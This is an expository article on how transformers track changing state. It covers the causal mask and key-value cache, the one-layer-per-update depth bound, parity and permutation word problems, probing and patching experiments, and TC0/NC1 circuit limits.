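# Incremental state tracking versus per-position recomputation in transformers

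## What a transformer carries from one token to the next

State tracking means working out which facts hold at a given point in a text, given a starting state and a sequence of changes. Examples include working out which box holds the key after three people have moved it, or where the pieces stand after twenty moves of chess. A language model needs to do this whenever a text describes a world that changes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer could track state in two broad ways. It could hold a representation of the current state and update it with each new word, or it could keep information about all the earlier words and work the state out again wherever the state matters. Experiments are needed to determine which a given model does, but the way information moves through the architecture makes the first method difficult.

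### Tokens, positions and layers

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position, and each position has its own column of computation. At the bottom of the column, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for the token and adds information about its position. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 layers.

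Each layer works in two stages, one operating across the sequence and one across the features (Turner, 2023, *An Introduction to Transformers*). The first stage, attention, computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position, using fixed matrices learned in training. For position $t$, it compares the query $q_t$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ it can attend to, gives position $j$ a weight proportional to $\exp(q_t \cdot k_j)$, and takes the weighted average of the values. Each layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The second stage is a small feedforward network that transforms the vector at each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions.

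Both stages add their output to the vector they started from. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. Every layer reads from it and writes back into it, and an attention head copies information from one token's residual stream to another's.

Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets the attention weight on all later positions to zero, so position $t$ can draw only on positions 1 to $t$. Turner points out that adding a token at the end therefore changes none of the vectors at earlier positions, which lets the model make its predictions for every position in a single pass during training. When the model generates text, it converts the vector at the top of the last column into probabilities for the next token, a sampling program picks one,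 and that token starts a new column.

### What the cache does and does not settle

The earlier columns never change, so they need to be computed only once. Software that runs language models therefore saves the keys and values from every layer at every position in a key-value cache, and reuses them when it processes each new token.

The cache is, in one sense, the model's running state. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves that the cache after $n+1$ tokens is a fixed function of the cache after $n$ tokens and the new token, which is the form of a state update. But the text determines every number in the cache. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that a value is the normalised residual vector times a fixed matrix, and a key is the same with a rotation that depends only on the position.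 If the cache is deleted, running the text through the model again produces the same keys and values. They tested this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generating 30 tokens once with the cache and once by reprocessing the whole text at every step. Each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, compared cached and uncached runs of three models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic, where the two runs add the same numbers in different orders. All 31,500 pairs of outputs differed somewhere. The models solved fewer than 7% of the problems in either mode, which is low enough to raise doubts about the set-up. The control is still informative. In 32-bit arithmetic,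 on 600 problems per model, no tokens changed, so the differences came from rounding rather than from extra information in the cache.

We can't tell how a model tracks state from the fact that it has a cache. Suppose one model keeps a running state in its columns and another pieces the state together from the raw words each time. Deleting and rebuilding the cache leaves the output of both unchanged, because rerunning the earlier columns repeats whatever they computed, including any running state. The models differ in which earlier results the column at position $t$ uses. In the first model it uses a finished state from the position before, while in the second it uses scattered facts about many tokens.

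### One layer per update

Write $h_t^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, with $h_t^{(0)}$ for the vector at the bottom. The causal mask and the two stages of a layer together give

$$h_t^{(l)} = F_l\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, h_2^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_t^{(l-1)}\big).$$

Every term on the right has the superscript $l-1$, so layer $l$ at position $t$ can read the inputs to layer $l$ at earlier positions but not its outputs there. This is true even in token-by-token generation, when those outputs are already in memory, because only layer $l+1$ and the layers above it have connections that read them.

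Now let $s_t$ be the state after token $t$, and suppose the model computes it from the previous state and the new token, $s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)$. If $s_{t-1}$ is first complete after layer $l$ at position $t-1$, the earliest layer at position $t$ that can read it is $l+1$, so $s_t$ is complete after layer $l+1$ at best. The next state is complete after layer $l+2$ at best, and so on. With $d_t$ for the layer at which $s_t$ is first complete,

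$$d_t \ge d_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad d_t \ge d_1 + (t-1).$$

A model with $L$ layers can make at most $L$ such updates in a row. In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) centre their case against purely feedforward models on this limit. They argue that each new state must lie in a deeper layer than the last, until no layers remain.

The bound applies to a chain of updates in which each update depends on the previous one. It still allows a single layer to apply many updates at once if they can be processed together.

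A transformer can also compute a state in too late a layer for it to be of much use, because later tokens can use the state only in the layers above that one. Mozer and colleagues illustrate this with a story in which Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. In work they cite on Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the vector for "bank" was ambiguous in the shallow layers and settled on the riverside meaning only in deep ones. If the meaning settles in layer 6, for example, layers 1 to 6 at every later position can't use it, and a later question about a cash machine can set off the wrong associations in those layers before the right meaning is available.

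### Four strategies

*Incremental tracking* computes each new state from the new token and a stored representation of the complete previous state. A recurrent neural network, the older design that passes one vector from token to token, does this naturally and needs no extra depth for longer texts. A transformer that tracks state this way needs another layer for each update.

*Recomputation* derives the state at a position from stored information about many earlier tokens, without using a completed earlier state. It requires that the long chain of updates reduce to a function that a few layers can evaluate directly, which Mozer and colleagues write as $s_t = g(s_0, x_1, \dots, x_t)$. Whether a suitable $g$ exists depends on the problem.

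*Parallel composition*, also called an associative scan, combines neighbouring changes into larger blocks, layer by layer, until one block covers the whole sequence. The model stores these changes rather than states. For example, it can combine "swap boxes 1 and 2" followed by "swap boxes 2 and 3" into a single rearrangement without information about what the boxes contain.

In *retrieval at the query*, a model computes only the part of the state that a question asks about, and only after reading the question. Given a long story about boxes and the question "What is in box C?", the model can go back to just the sentences that mention box C. It never has to represent the contents of all the boxes together.

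### The parity of a string of bits

The smallest useful example of state tracking is parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s. Its two states are like the positions of a light switch that starts off. Each 1 flips the switch, and each 0 leaves it as it is. The string 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 contains five 1s, so the light ends up on.

To track parity with a running bit, each position reads the parity from the position to its left and flips it if its own token is a 1. The first bit is its own parity, so position 2 finishes after layer 1, position 3 after layer 2, and a string of a thousand bits needs 999 layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) describe this as the solution a transformer could copy from a recurrent network, with one layer per transition, and they call anything substantially shallower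 a shortcut.

Counting is such a shortcut. An attention head that puts equal weight on all eight positions outputs the average of the bits, 5/8. Multiplying this by the string's length gives the count, 5, and the model then checks whether 5 is odd, without computing any intermediate parities. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, used this method to build a two-layer transformer for strings of any length. The first layer finds the share of 1s, and the second uses position vectors that alternate between even and odd positions to check whether the count is odd. These position vectors depend on the total length, which a model reading from left to right does not have in advance. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, removed that requirement with a four-layer construction that uses ordinary attention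 and a causal mask.

They also proved that no single one-layer transformer can compute parity for inputs of every length. The proof uses the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length $n$. This average is $n$ for parity, because every flip changes the answer, but it grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{n}$ for a one-layer transformer. The result is compatible with the one-layer construction of Liu and colleagues, because they build a network for a given length and let it get wider as the length grows. In their construction, attention forms the running counts and the feedforward network reduces them to odd or even. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that a layer without a feedforward network must also grow with the input, since the minimum number of heads for the parity of $k$ bits is $k$.

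A third method is pairwise combination. In layer 1, each position combines its own bit with the one immediately to the left to get the parity of a two-bit block. In layer 2, it combines its block with the block that ends two places back, and in layer 3 with the one that ends four places back. Blocks double in size with every layer, except that those near the start stop growing once they reach the first bit.

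| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity so far (the correct answer) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 (last 2 bits) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 2 (last 4 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After layer 3 (last 8 bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Three layers give the right answer at all eight positions. In general, about $\log_2 n$ layers are enough for $n$ bits, so ten are enough for a thousand bits. Parallel composition still uses some completed earlier states. In the last step, position 8 reads the parity of the first four bits from position 4. But that state is four tokens back, and no position has to wait for the one just before it.

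Counting works for parity because the order of the flips does not matter. Order does matter when shuffling objects, so counting how often each shuffle occurred is not enough to determine the result. Pairwise combination still works because it keeps neighbours in order, and Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can use it to simulate any finite-state system in a number of layers proportional to $\log n$. Circuit complexity addresses which systems can be simulated with a fixed number of layers at every length. Retrieval at the query does not help with parity, because every bit affects the answer.

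### Does a model start from scratch at every token?

People often say that a transformer starts over after each token. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt (2025) writes that after producing a token, a model runs again with its intermediate states "completely wiped". Lunt compares this to a person who must stop thinking every ten seconds, write down one word, and lose all memory of the problem except for the words written so far.

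Part of this is right. The computation for a new token starts at the first layer with that token and its position, and the previous token's final-layer vector does not feed into it. The model also has no private memory besides the text. *State over Tokens* (2025) describes the activations as recreated identically from scratch in each cycle, and the cache as a way to avoid that recomputation. Later tokens cannot access the values inside each feedforward network either, because attention reads only what the network added to the residual stream. Lunt is also right that the number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can take per token.

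The claim is wrong about the wiping. When the new token comes in, the earlier columns are available at every layer, whether the software saved them or rebuilt them, and they contain the results of earlier processing as well as the words. If layer 20 computed ten tokens ago that the bank is a riverside, layer 21 can use that result now. In Lunt's analogy, the person would get back the complete notes from every earlier ten-second session, but in the fifth second of the current session, for example, they could consult only what the earlier sessions had on paper by the end of their fourth second. This person would forget very little but could not begin a session where the last one ended.

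In an ordinary transformer, the only path from the top layer back to the bottom is the generated token. A model that writes "odd" or "even" after each bit can take its last written answer as input for the next, so a few layers suffice for a string of any length. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, uses the same path. The path carries little information, since a choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens conveys at most about 17 bits, whereas the vector it came from has thousands of components. Mozer and colleagues call this approach a cop-out for the sort of inference that people make without noticing, such as picking the right sense of "bank", and favour architectures that feed deep activations back directly. The path is also unavailable while the model processes a prompt, because the user's text supplies each next token. Nothing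 that the top layer has computed about the story so far gets back to the bottom, and the model has to track the story within its fixed number of layers.

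## How experiments can tell a running state from a rebuilt one

Two models can track state in different ways and still produce the same text, so researchers have to examine the activations. They can read facts out of the activations, or they can overwrite them or cut the attention links between positions and measure the effect on the answer.

### Probes and patches

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from the activations of a fixed model. For a residual-stream vector $h$, it computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which gives a probability for each possible value of the fact, such as box A, B or C for a coin's location. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on some texts and tests them on others. High accuracy means that the fact is present in a linearly readable form at that position and layer, though the model may not use it.

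Activation patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on a clean input $x$ and on a corrupted input $x'$ that differs from it in a controlled way, then runs $x'$ again while overwriting some activation $h$ with its value from the clean run. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, score the outcome with the normalised logit difference. If $\hat y$ is the model's answer to the clean input and $\hat y'$ its answer to the corrupted one,

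$$\mathrm{LD}(\cdot) = \log p(\hat y \mid \cdot) - \log p(\hat y' \mid \cdot), \qquad \mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x';\, h \leftarrow h^{\text{clean}}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If LD is 4 on the clean input, −4 on the corrupted one, and 2 after the patch, the NLD is 6/8, or 0.75.

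### Five experiments and what each strategy predicts

In the table, the "donor" is the story that supplies the patched activations, and the "original mentions" are the words that first say where things are.

| Experiment | Incremental tracking | Recomputation | Parallel composition | Retrieval at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the whole state before any question | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds, in deeper layers for longer stories | Fails; a probe can read only the queried part, after the question |
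| Probe for successive states, layer by layer | Each state appears at least one layer after the one before | All states appear after the same few layers | The number of positions with a finished state doubles with each layer | Earlier and final states of the queried part appear in the same layers |
| Patch a prefix at each layer | Steady staircase | Flat cut-off | Exponential curve | Flat cut-off |
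| Patch the position just after a change | Answers about every box follow the donor's state | Answers stay the same or follow the donor's change | Answers follow the donor's state if the block there reaches back to the start, otherwise its change | Answers stay the same or follow the donor's change |
| Stop the question from attending to the original mentions | Survives | Fails | Survives | Fails |
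| Stop the positions in between from attending to the original mentions | Fails | Survives | Fails | Survives |

No row separates all four strategies. Incremental tracking and parallel composition spread the work over the layers differently, so telling them apart takes layer-by-layer probes or prefix patches. It also takes a story with several changes, because the two can look the same when there is only one. Recomputation and retrieval at the query differ in whether the model works out the parts of the state that aren't queried, and only a probe for the whole state can show that.

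### Probing a short story

One example story is "The key is in box A, the coin is in box B and the ring is in box C. Anna swaps the contents of boxes A and B." The text then continues "Box A contains the", and the right next word is "coin".

To look for a complete state, a researcher would train three probes, one per object, on the vector at the last full stop, before the text has singled out a box. The training data would be thousands of stories with the same frame and different arrangements. If all three probes work on new stories, the model has the whole state at that point. If they fail, but a probe at the final "the" can predict whether the coin is in the box that the question names, the model has computed only the part it needs.

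Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, ran this comparison with seven boxes and 100 possible objects. They could read the contents of the queried box but not the whole state. They scored only the objects each story mentions, because "not present" is nearly always right for the rest. Their main whole-state probes read activations at the final "the", which could miss a state held only at the full stop, but probes at the full stop did no better.

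A probe's result can depend on the position it reads from. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) tested whether probes could detect program edits that change a variable's role. Accuracy was 49.5% to 59.4% at the variable's name, which can come before the expression that determines its role, and 79.0% to 91.5% at the end of the statement.

A probe's score also needs a baseline. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

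$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

With seven boxes and one swap, five of the seven objects never move, so a probe that picked up only the opening description would be right 71% of the time. That is the floor, and the ceiling is 100% because the text determines where everything is. A score of 80% therefore covers only 30% of the gap between them. Some published probes have done little or no better than their floor. Probes on Meta's Llama-2 predicted the coordinates of places in New York City with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.22 to 0.36, but Garg got 0.33 from fragments of the place names alone. One well-known Othello probe scored below its floor.

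Even a probe score well above the floor does not show that the model uses the fact. Tang and colleagues could read at a box's label that an object had left the box, but when they erased this information there, the model still left the object out of its answers. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) found that in looped transformers, which run the same layers several times, an answer became readable two to four loops before later positions could compute with the underlying state. Freezing the state as soon as the answer was readable made later computation fail. Incremental tracking depends on when the next position can use the state, and a probe can give too early an estimate of that.

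A failed probe is also hard to interpret. The state might exist in a form that no linear map can read, or be spread over several positions. A nonlinear probe on many positions would detect more, but with enough capacity it could compute the swap itself. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) credits Sutter and colleagues with the extreme case, in which a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Running the same probe on a network with random weights gives some protection, since a high score there can't reflect anything the model learned. Patching avoids the problem of format because it copies the whole vector.

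### Following states through the layers

A probe at each layer can show the order in which states become readable. Li and colleagues train probes to read the state $s_t$ at position $t$, then count how many positions have a readable state after each layer. In a sequence of $T$ changes, the share of readable positions after layer $l$ is about $l/T$ for step-by-step tracking and $2^l/T$ for parallel composition. A method of fixed depth makes all positions readable after the same few layers.

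Tang and colleagues test whether, at the last word before the answer, the model starts from the queried box's first contents and applies the changes one per layer. If it does, probes for earlier contents should peak in earlier layers. If it combines the first contents and all the changes at once, those probes should peak in the same layer as the probe for the final contents, but with lower accuracy. Their accuracy can still be above chance, because a box's earlier and final contents often overlap.

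Prefix patching can show the order of computation without a probe. The clean and corrupted sequences differ only in the first item, and the patch restores the clean vectors at positions 1 to $i$ at one layer. In the parity example, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, flipping the first bit changes the answer at position 8 from odd to even, and the shortest prefix that restores "odd" depends on which method the model uses.

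| Method | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Pairwise combination | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Counting in one layer | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With pairwise combination, the first bit reaches position 8 through positions 2 and 4, so a patch must include whichever of these positions holds the bit at the patched layer. The running bit and pairwise combination give the same result up to layer 1, so the test needs long sequences. Li and colleagues used sequences of 100 permutations and found roughly exponential curves.

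They call such a signature necessary but not sufficient, because a model that merges neighbouring blocks by memorised rules of thumb would produce the same curve as one that multiplies permutations correctly. The pattern can rule out the staircase, and therefore a chain of one update per layer, more firmly than it can establish any particular algorithm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires stronger evidence for a positive claim: patching restores the behaviour, removing the proposed circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

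### Patching the full stop after the swap

If the model finishes computing a state at the full stop after "boxes A and B", replacing the vector there should change later answers, even though the model can still attend to the first sentence. The replacement may not change the answers of a model that recomputes the state from the first sentence.

If the donor had the same first sentence as the original but a different swap, a patch that moved only the swap would give the same answers as one that moved the whole state. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, avoid this problem by building input pairs in which each kind of information a patch could move leads to a different answer. For the box story, this donor works: "The ring is in box A, the key is in box B and the coin is in box C. Anna swaps the contents of boxes B and C."

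| Question | The patch has no effect | The patch moves the complete state | The patch moves only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A contains the | coin | ring | key |
| Box B contains the | key | coin | ring |
| Box C contains the | ring | key | coin |

The experimenter repeats the patch at every layer and asks about all three boxes. Only a complete state should move all the answers to the middle column. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, ran a similar test at the full stop after a swap and at the colon just before the answer. The effect was stronger at the colon. A weak effect at the full stop could also mean that the model has spread the state over the whole sentence. Patching several neighbouring positions together partly solves this problem, but it can also replace the words that describe the swap.

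The method works better for swaps than for removals. Tang and colleagues point out that the sign of a successful removal is the absence of a word, and that many of the obvious donor stories are impossible because an object can't be removed from a box that never held it.

Patching can also put a model in a condition it would never reach by itself. In the box story, the first sentence puts the key in box A, while the patched full stop reflects a story in which the ring was there. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that patched activations often fall outside the model's natural range, across many kinds of intervention. A patch might then work by activating a pathway that is normally inactive. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Makelov and colleagues showed that this can happen when a patch replaces only part of a vector,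 and Wu and colleagues disputed how common it is. Using closely matched inputs reduces the risk. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) also checks that replacing an activation with its own value leaves the prediction unchanged, but acknowledges that a patch may transfer other information along with the target.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout sets chosen attention weights to zero, so that one group of positions can't attend to another. In the box story, one block stops "Box A contains the" from attending to the first sentence. A model with a finished state at the full stop still answers "coin", but a model that has to look up the coin in the first sentence fails. The opposite block stops the second sentence from attending to the first. The second sentence still describes a swap of A and B, but its positions receive no information about what the boxes hold. The model therefore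 can't update a running state there, though it can still combine the two sentences at the question. Blocking attention from the question to the whole second sentence would be a poor test, because it would remove information about the swap that every model needs.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) applied the second kind of block to mental arithmetic. Given "A + B + C =" with numbers in place of the letters, a model could compute a subtotal at B and add C later. They tested Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each position's vector with its average over many sums containing the same token, which removed all information about the other numbers. After that, only the last position could read the others, and only for two layers. The restricted model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right, so the model doesn't need a subtotal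 at an intermediate position, though the full model might compute one anyway. When the additions were phrased as word problems or Python code, the figure was 0.5% or less.

When Mamidanna and colleagues simply let each token attend only to itself and the start marker during the early layers, the model got nothing right. They attributed this to the loss of background processing, such as recognising that the text is a sum, but the failure could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a subtotal. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore pairs each knockout with controls that block other links in the same layers. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) found that scoring can also mislead, because after some blocks a model often referred to the right entity in different words, which an exact-match score would count as a failure.

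Information can also reach other positions before the blocked layers begin. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) therefore blocks a range of layers rather than one. *The Right Source Is Not Enough* (2026) blocks a passage only from layer 18 up, and notes that the passage may already have influenced other positions by then. If a model still answers correctly without access to the original mentions, it has copied something forward, but that may be only "the key was in A" rather than a complete state.

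Redundant routes cause the opposite error. Gandikota and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model from Alibaba, a strip of panels and asked for the letter inside the star. The model works out which panel is meant at the word "star" and uses that information at the colon before its answer. Stopping the colon from attending to "star" left 99.7% of answers correct, and stopping the tokens in between from attending to "star" left 90.6% correct. Either result alone would suggest that the blocked route hardly matters, but blocking both left only 25.3% correct.

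In a second task, the model had to list the letters from all the matching panels, and so keep track of those it had already written. Gandikota and colleagues argue that the model can't carry this record forward as a running state, because it would run out of layers, and must rebuild it at every token. They tested lists that began with the letter from the second matching panel, followed by the letter from the first, and hid the older letter from the final comma. This would do no harm if the latest letter held a complete record, but the model would lose track of the hidden letter if the comma had to read each letter directly. The model repeated the hidden letter in 52.8% of cases and moved on correctly in 45.4%, so later tokens carried part of the record forward, but not reliably all of it.

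## What a fixed number of layers can compute

Counting is enough to compute parity, but tracking a shuffle also requires knowing the order of the swaps. Suppose box A holds the key, box B the coin and box C the ring. Swapping A and B, then B and C, leaves coin, ring, key. Swapping B and C first leaves ring, key, coin, even though each swap still occurs once. Whether a fixed number of layers can track such sequences at every length appears to depend on how many boxes there are.

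### The word problem

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Applying two permutations in a row gives another permutation, and every permutation has an inverse that undoes it, so the permutations of $k$ objects form a group. The group for three objects, S3, has 6 members, and S5, for five objects, has 120.

The word problem for a group takes a sequence of members $g_1, g_2, \dots, g_n$ and asks for their product, the single member with the same effect as the whole sequence. Here is a short case in S5, starting from the row 1 2 3 4 5:

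| Change | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| Swap the first and second places | 2 1 3 4 5 |
| Swap the second and fifth places | 2 5 3 4 1 |
| Move the last object to the front | 1 2 5 3 4 |

The product leaves objects 1 and 2 where they started and moves object 5 in front of 3 and 4. Combining the last two changes first gives the same result. Together they turn any row *a b c d e* into *b a e c d*, and applying this to 2 1 3 4 5 gives 1 2 5 3 4. Parallel composition relies on being able to group neighbouring changes in any way.

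### Circuits with fixed and growing depth

Theorists study the limits of transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates that takes $n$ bits and outputs one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Each circuit handles one input length, so covering all lengths requires a family of circuits, one for each $n$. Both circuit classes relevant here limit size to a polynomial in $n$.

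- **TC0** allows a constant depth, whatever the input length. Its gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in very few steps.
- **NC1** allows a depth proportional to $\log n$, but its AND and OR gates read only two inputs each.

TC0 contains parity, sorting, and whole-number multiplication and division, and everything in TC0 is also in NC1. The word problem for any finite group is also in NC1, because combining the elements in pairs takes about $\log_2 n$ rounds, and each round needs a fixed number of gates per pair.

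Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a fixed-depth transformer lies in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outline the usual argument, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits together. Attention is the hardest operation to build because it averages values from up to $n$ positions, but majority gates can do this in constant depth. A model with $L$ layers therefore becomes a circuit whose depth is $L$ times a constant, and a longer text increases only the circuit's width.

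The proof assumes that the model stores each number in about $\log n$ bits. With a constant number of bits, a transformer falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates and can't compute parity at every length. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave fixed-depth models blank filler tokens as extra workspace. They found that these models compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with growing precision, whatever their width. It is hard to say which assumption suits a real model better, because at 100,000 tokens $\log_2 n$ is about 17, close to the 16 bits that many models use.

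### Why five objects are hard

In 1986 David Barrington proved that the word problem for S5 is NC1-complete, which means a simple translation turns every problem in NC1 into a sequence of permutations of five objects. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, state the theorem for a yes-or-no version, where the task is only to decide whether the sequence returns all five objects to their starting positions.

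The proof represents each bit in a circuit by a sequence of permutations. If the bit is 0, the product of the sequence leaves everything in place. If the bit is 1, the product is a five-cycle, a permutation that moves all five objects round in a single loop. To build an AND gate from two such sequences $P$ and $Q$, carry out $P$, then $Q$, then undo $P$, then undo $Q$:

$$P \; Q \; P^{-1} \; Q^{-1}.$$

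If either bit is 0, the permutations cancel. If both are 1, the result depends on which cycles are used. Let $P$ be 1→2→3→4→5→1 and $Q$ be 1→3→5→4→2→1. Object 1 then goes to 2 under $P$, back to 1 under $Q$, to 5 when $P$ is undone and to 3 when $Q$ is undone. Tracing the other four objects the same way gives 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is also a five-cycle, so it can serve as the input to another gate. A NOT gate needs only one extra permutation, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of gates makes the sequence at most about four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ becomes a sequence of about $n^{2c}$ permutations, which is polynomial in $n$.

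The word problem for S5 is NC1-complete, so if a TC0 circuit family could solve it, TC0 circuits could solve every problem in NC1 and the two classes would be equal. Since a fixed-depth transformer lies in TC0, it can't track S5 at every input length unless TC0 = NC1. The same holds for other NC1-complete tasks, including tracking a chess game in certain notations.

Complexity theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but this was still a conjecture in early November 2026. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) assumes it. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of AI-generated results from October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, none with a title about TC0 and NC1. The question may be settled soon. Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist who writes the blog *Shtetl-Optimized*, reported later in November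 that OpenAI and Anthropic had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP. He now expects a proof of P ≠ NP before long.

### Why three objects are easier

Barrington's construction fails in S3. For any two members $P$ and $Q$ of S3, the combination $PQP^{-1}Q^{-1}$ is a rotation, which either moves all three objects round the circle or leaves them in place. Rotations give the same result in either order, so combining two rotations in the same way always gives the permutation that does nothing. A group is called soluble if repeating this step always ends that way. S3 and S4 are soluble, but S5 is not.

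A soluble group can be handled by a few rounds of counting. In S3, let $r$ be a rotation by one place and $s$ a particular swap. Every member can be written as $r^a s^b$, with $a$ equal to 0, 1 or 2 and $b$ equal to 0 or 1. Because $sr = r^{-1}s$, an odd number of swaps reverses the direction of the rotations that follow. If the $i$-th change is $r^{a_i}s^{b_i}$, the product is $r^A s^B$, where

$$B = \sum_i b_i \bmod 2, \qquad A = \sum_i (-1)^{b_1 + \dots + b_{i-1}}\, a_i \bmod 3.$$

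In the sequence $s, r, r, s, r$, one swap comes before the two middle rotations, so each counts as −1. Two swaps come before the last rotation, so it counts as +1. The total is −1, which is 2 modulo 3, and the two swaps cancel, so the product is $r^2$. A transformer can count the earlier swaps at every position in parallel and then add up the signed rotations, so no position needs the complete arrangement from the position before it.

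Liu and colleagues (2022) extended this idea with shortcuts for every finite-state system whose groups are all soluble. The number of layers depends on the system, not on the sequence length, although they build a separate network for each length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves a similar result for a single model that works at every length, using idealised attention that averages over the positions with the highest score. Its construction takes eight layers to count modulo a prime. S3 needs a count modulo 2 and another modulo 3, so 16 layers are enough.

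### Four kinds of change

Many changes in a text aren't permutations. If Anna replaces the coin in box B with a stamp, the new contents don't show what was there before, so no later step can undo the change from the state alone. A monoid generalises a group to allow changes that can't be undone. The 2026 hierarchy sorts state-tracking problems by their underlying monoid and illustrates each level with an operation on program variables.

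| Level | Typical change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R-trivial | Set a variable once | let x = 4 |
| Aperiodic | Overwrite a variable with a given value | x = 2 |
| Soluble | Change a variable using its own value | x = x + 5, wrapping round at a maximum |
| General finite | Swap variables or copy one into another | x, y = y, x |

Each level in the table includes the ones above it. When a variable is only overwritten, its current value is the one most recently written, so a single layer of the idealised attention can find it without using any earlier state. Adding to a variable requires a count, and swaps among five variables generate the permutation group S5.

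The level that a transformer can reach depends on assumptions about its arithmetic. Ordinary attention with fixed precision throughout handles r-trivial problems. Allowing more precision inside the attention average adds some, but not all, of the aperiodic problems. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the idealised attention with about $\log n$ bits can solve all the soluble problems and no others. Under the same assumption, ordinary attention with that precision can't go beyond the soluble level, but nobody yet knows whether it can solve all the soluble problems.

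### More layers or more tokens

A model can get past the limit if its depth grows with the input. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough for every finite-state problem, including S5. This depth grows very slowly, since combining a million changes in pairs takes only 20 rounds. If each round took two layers, a 32-layer model could combine 65,536 changes. A model can also get the extra depth by running the same layers repeatedly. Svete and colleagues prove that, with about $\log n$ repetitions, growing precision and filler tokens, such a model can solve every problem in a class that contains NC1.

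Chain of thought avoids the limit, as it does for parity, by writing the state into the text after each change. This is incremental tracking, with the complete state passing through tokens instead of layers. One written state per change is enough for S5. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer that writes about $\log n$ steps is still within TC0, while a polynomial number of steps lets an idealised transformer solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

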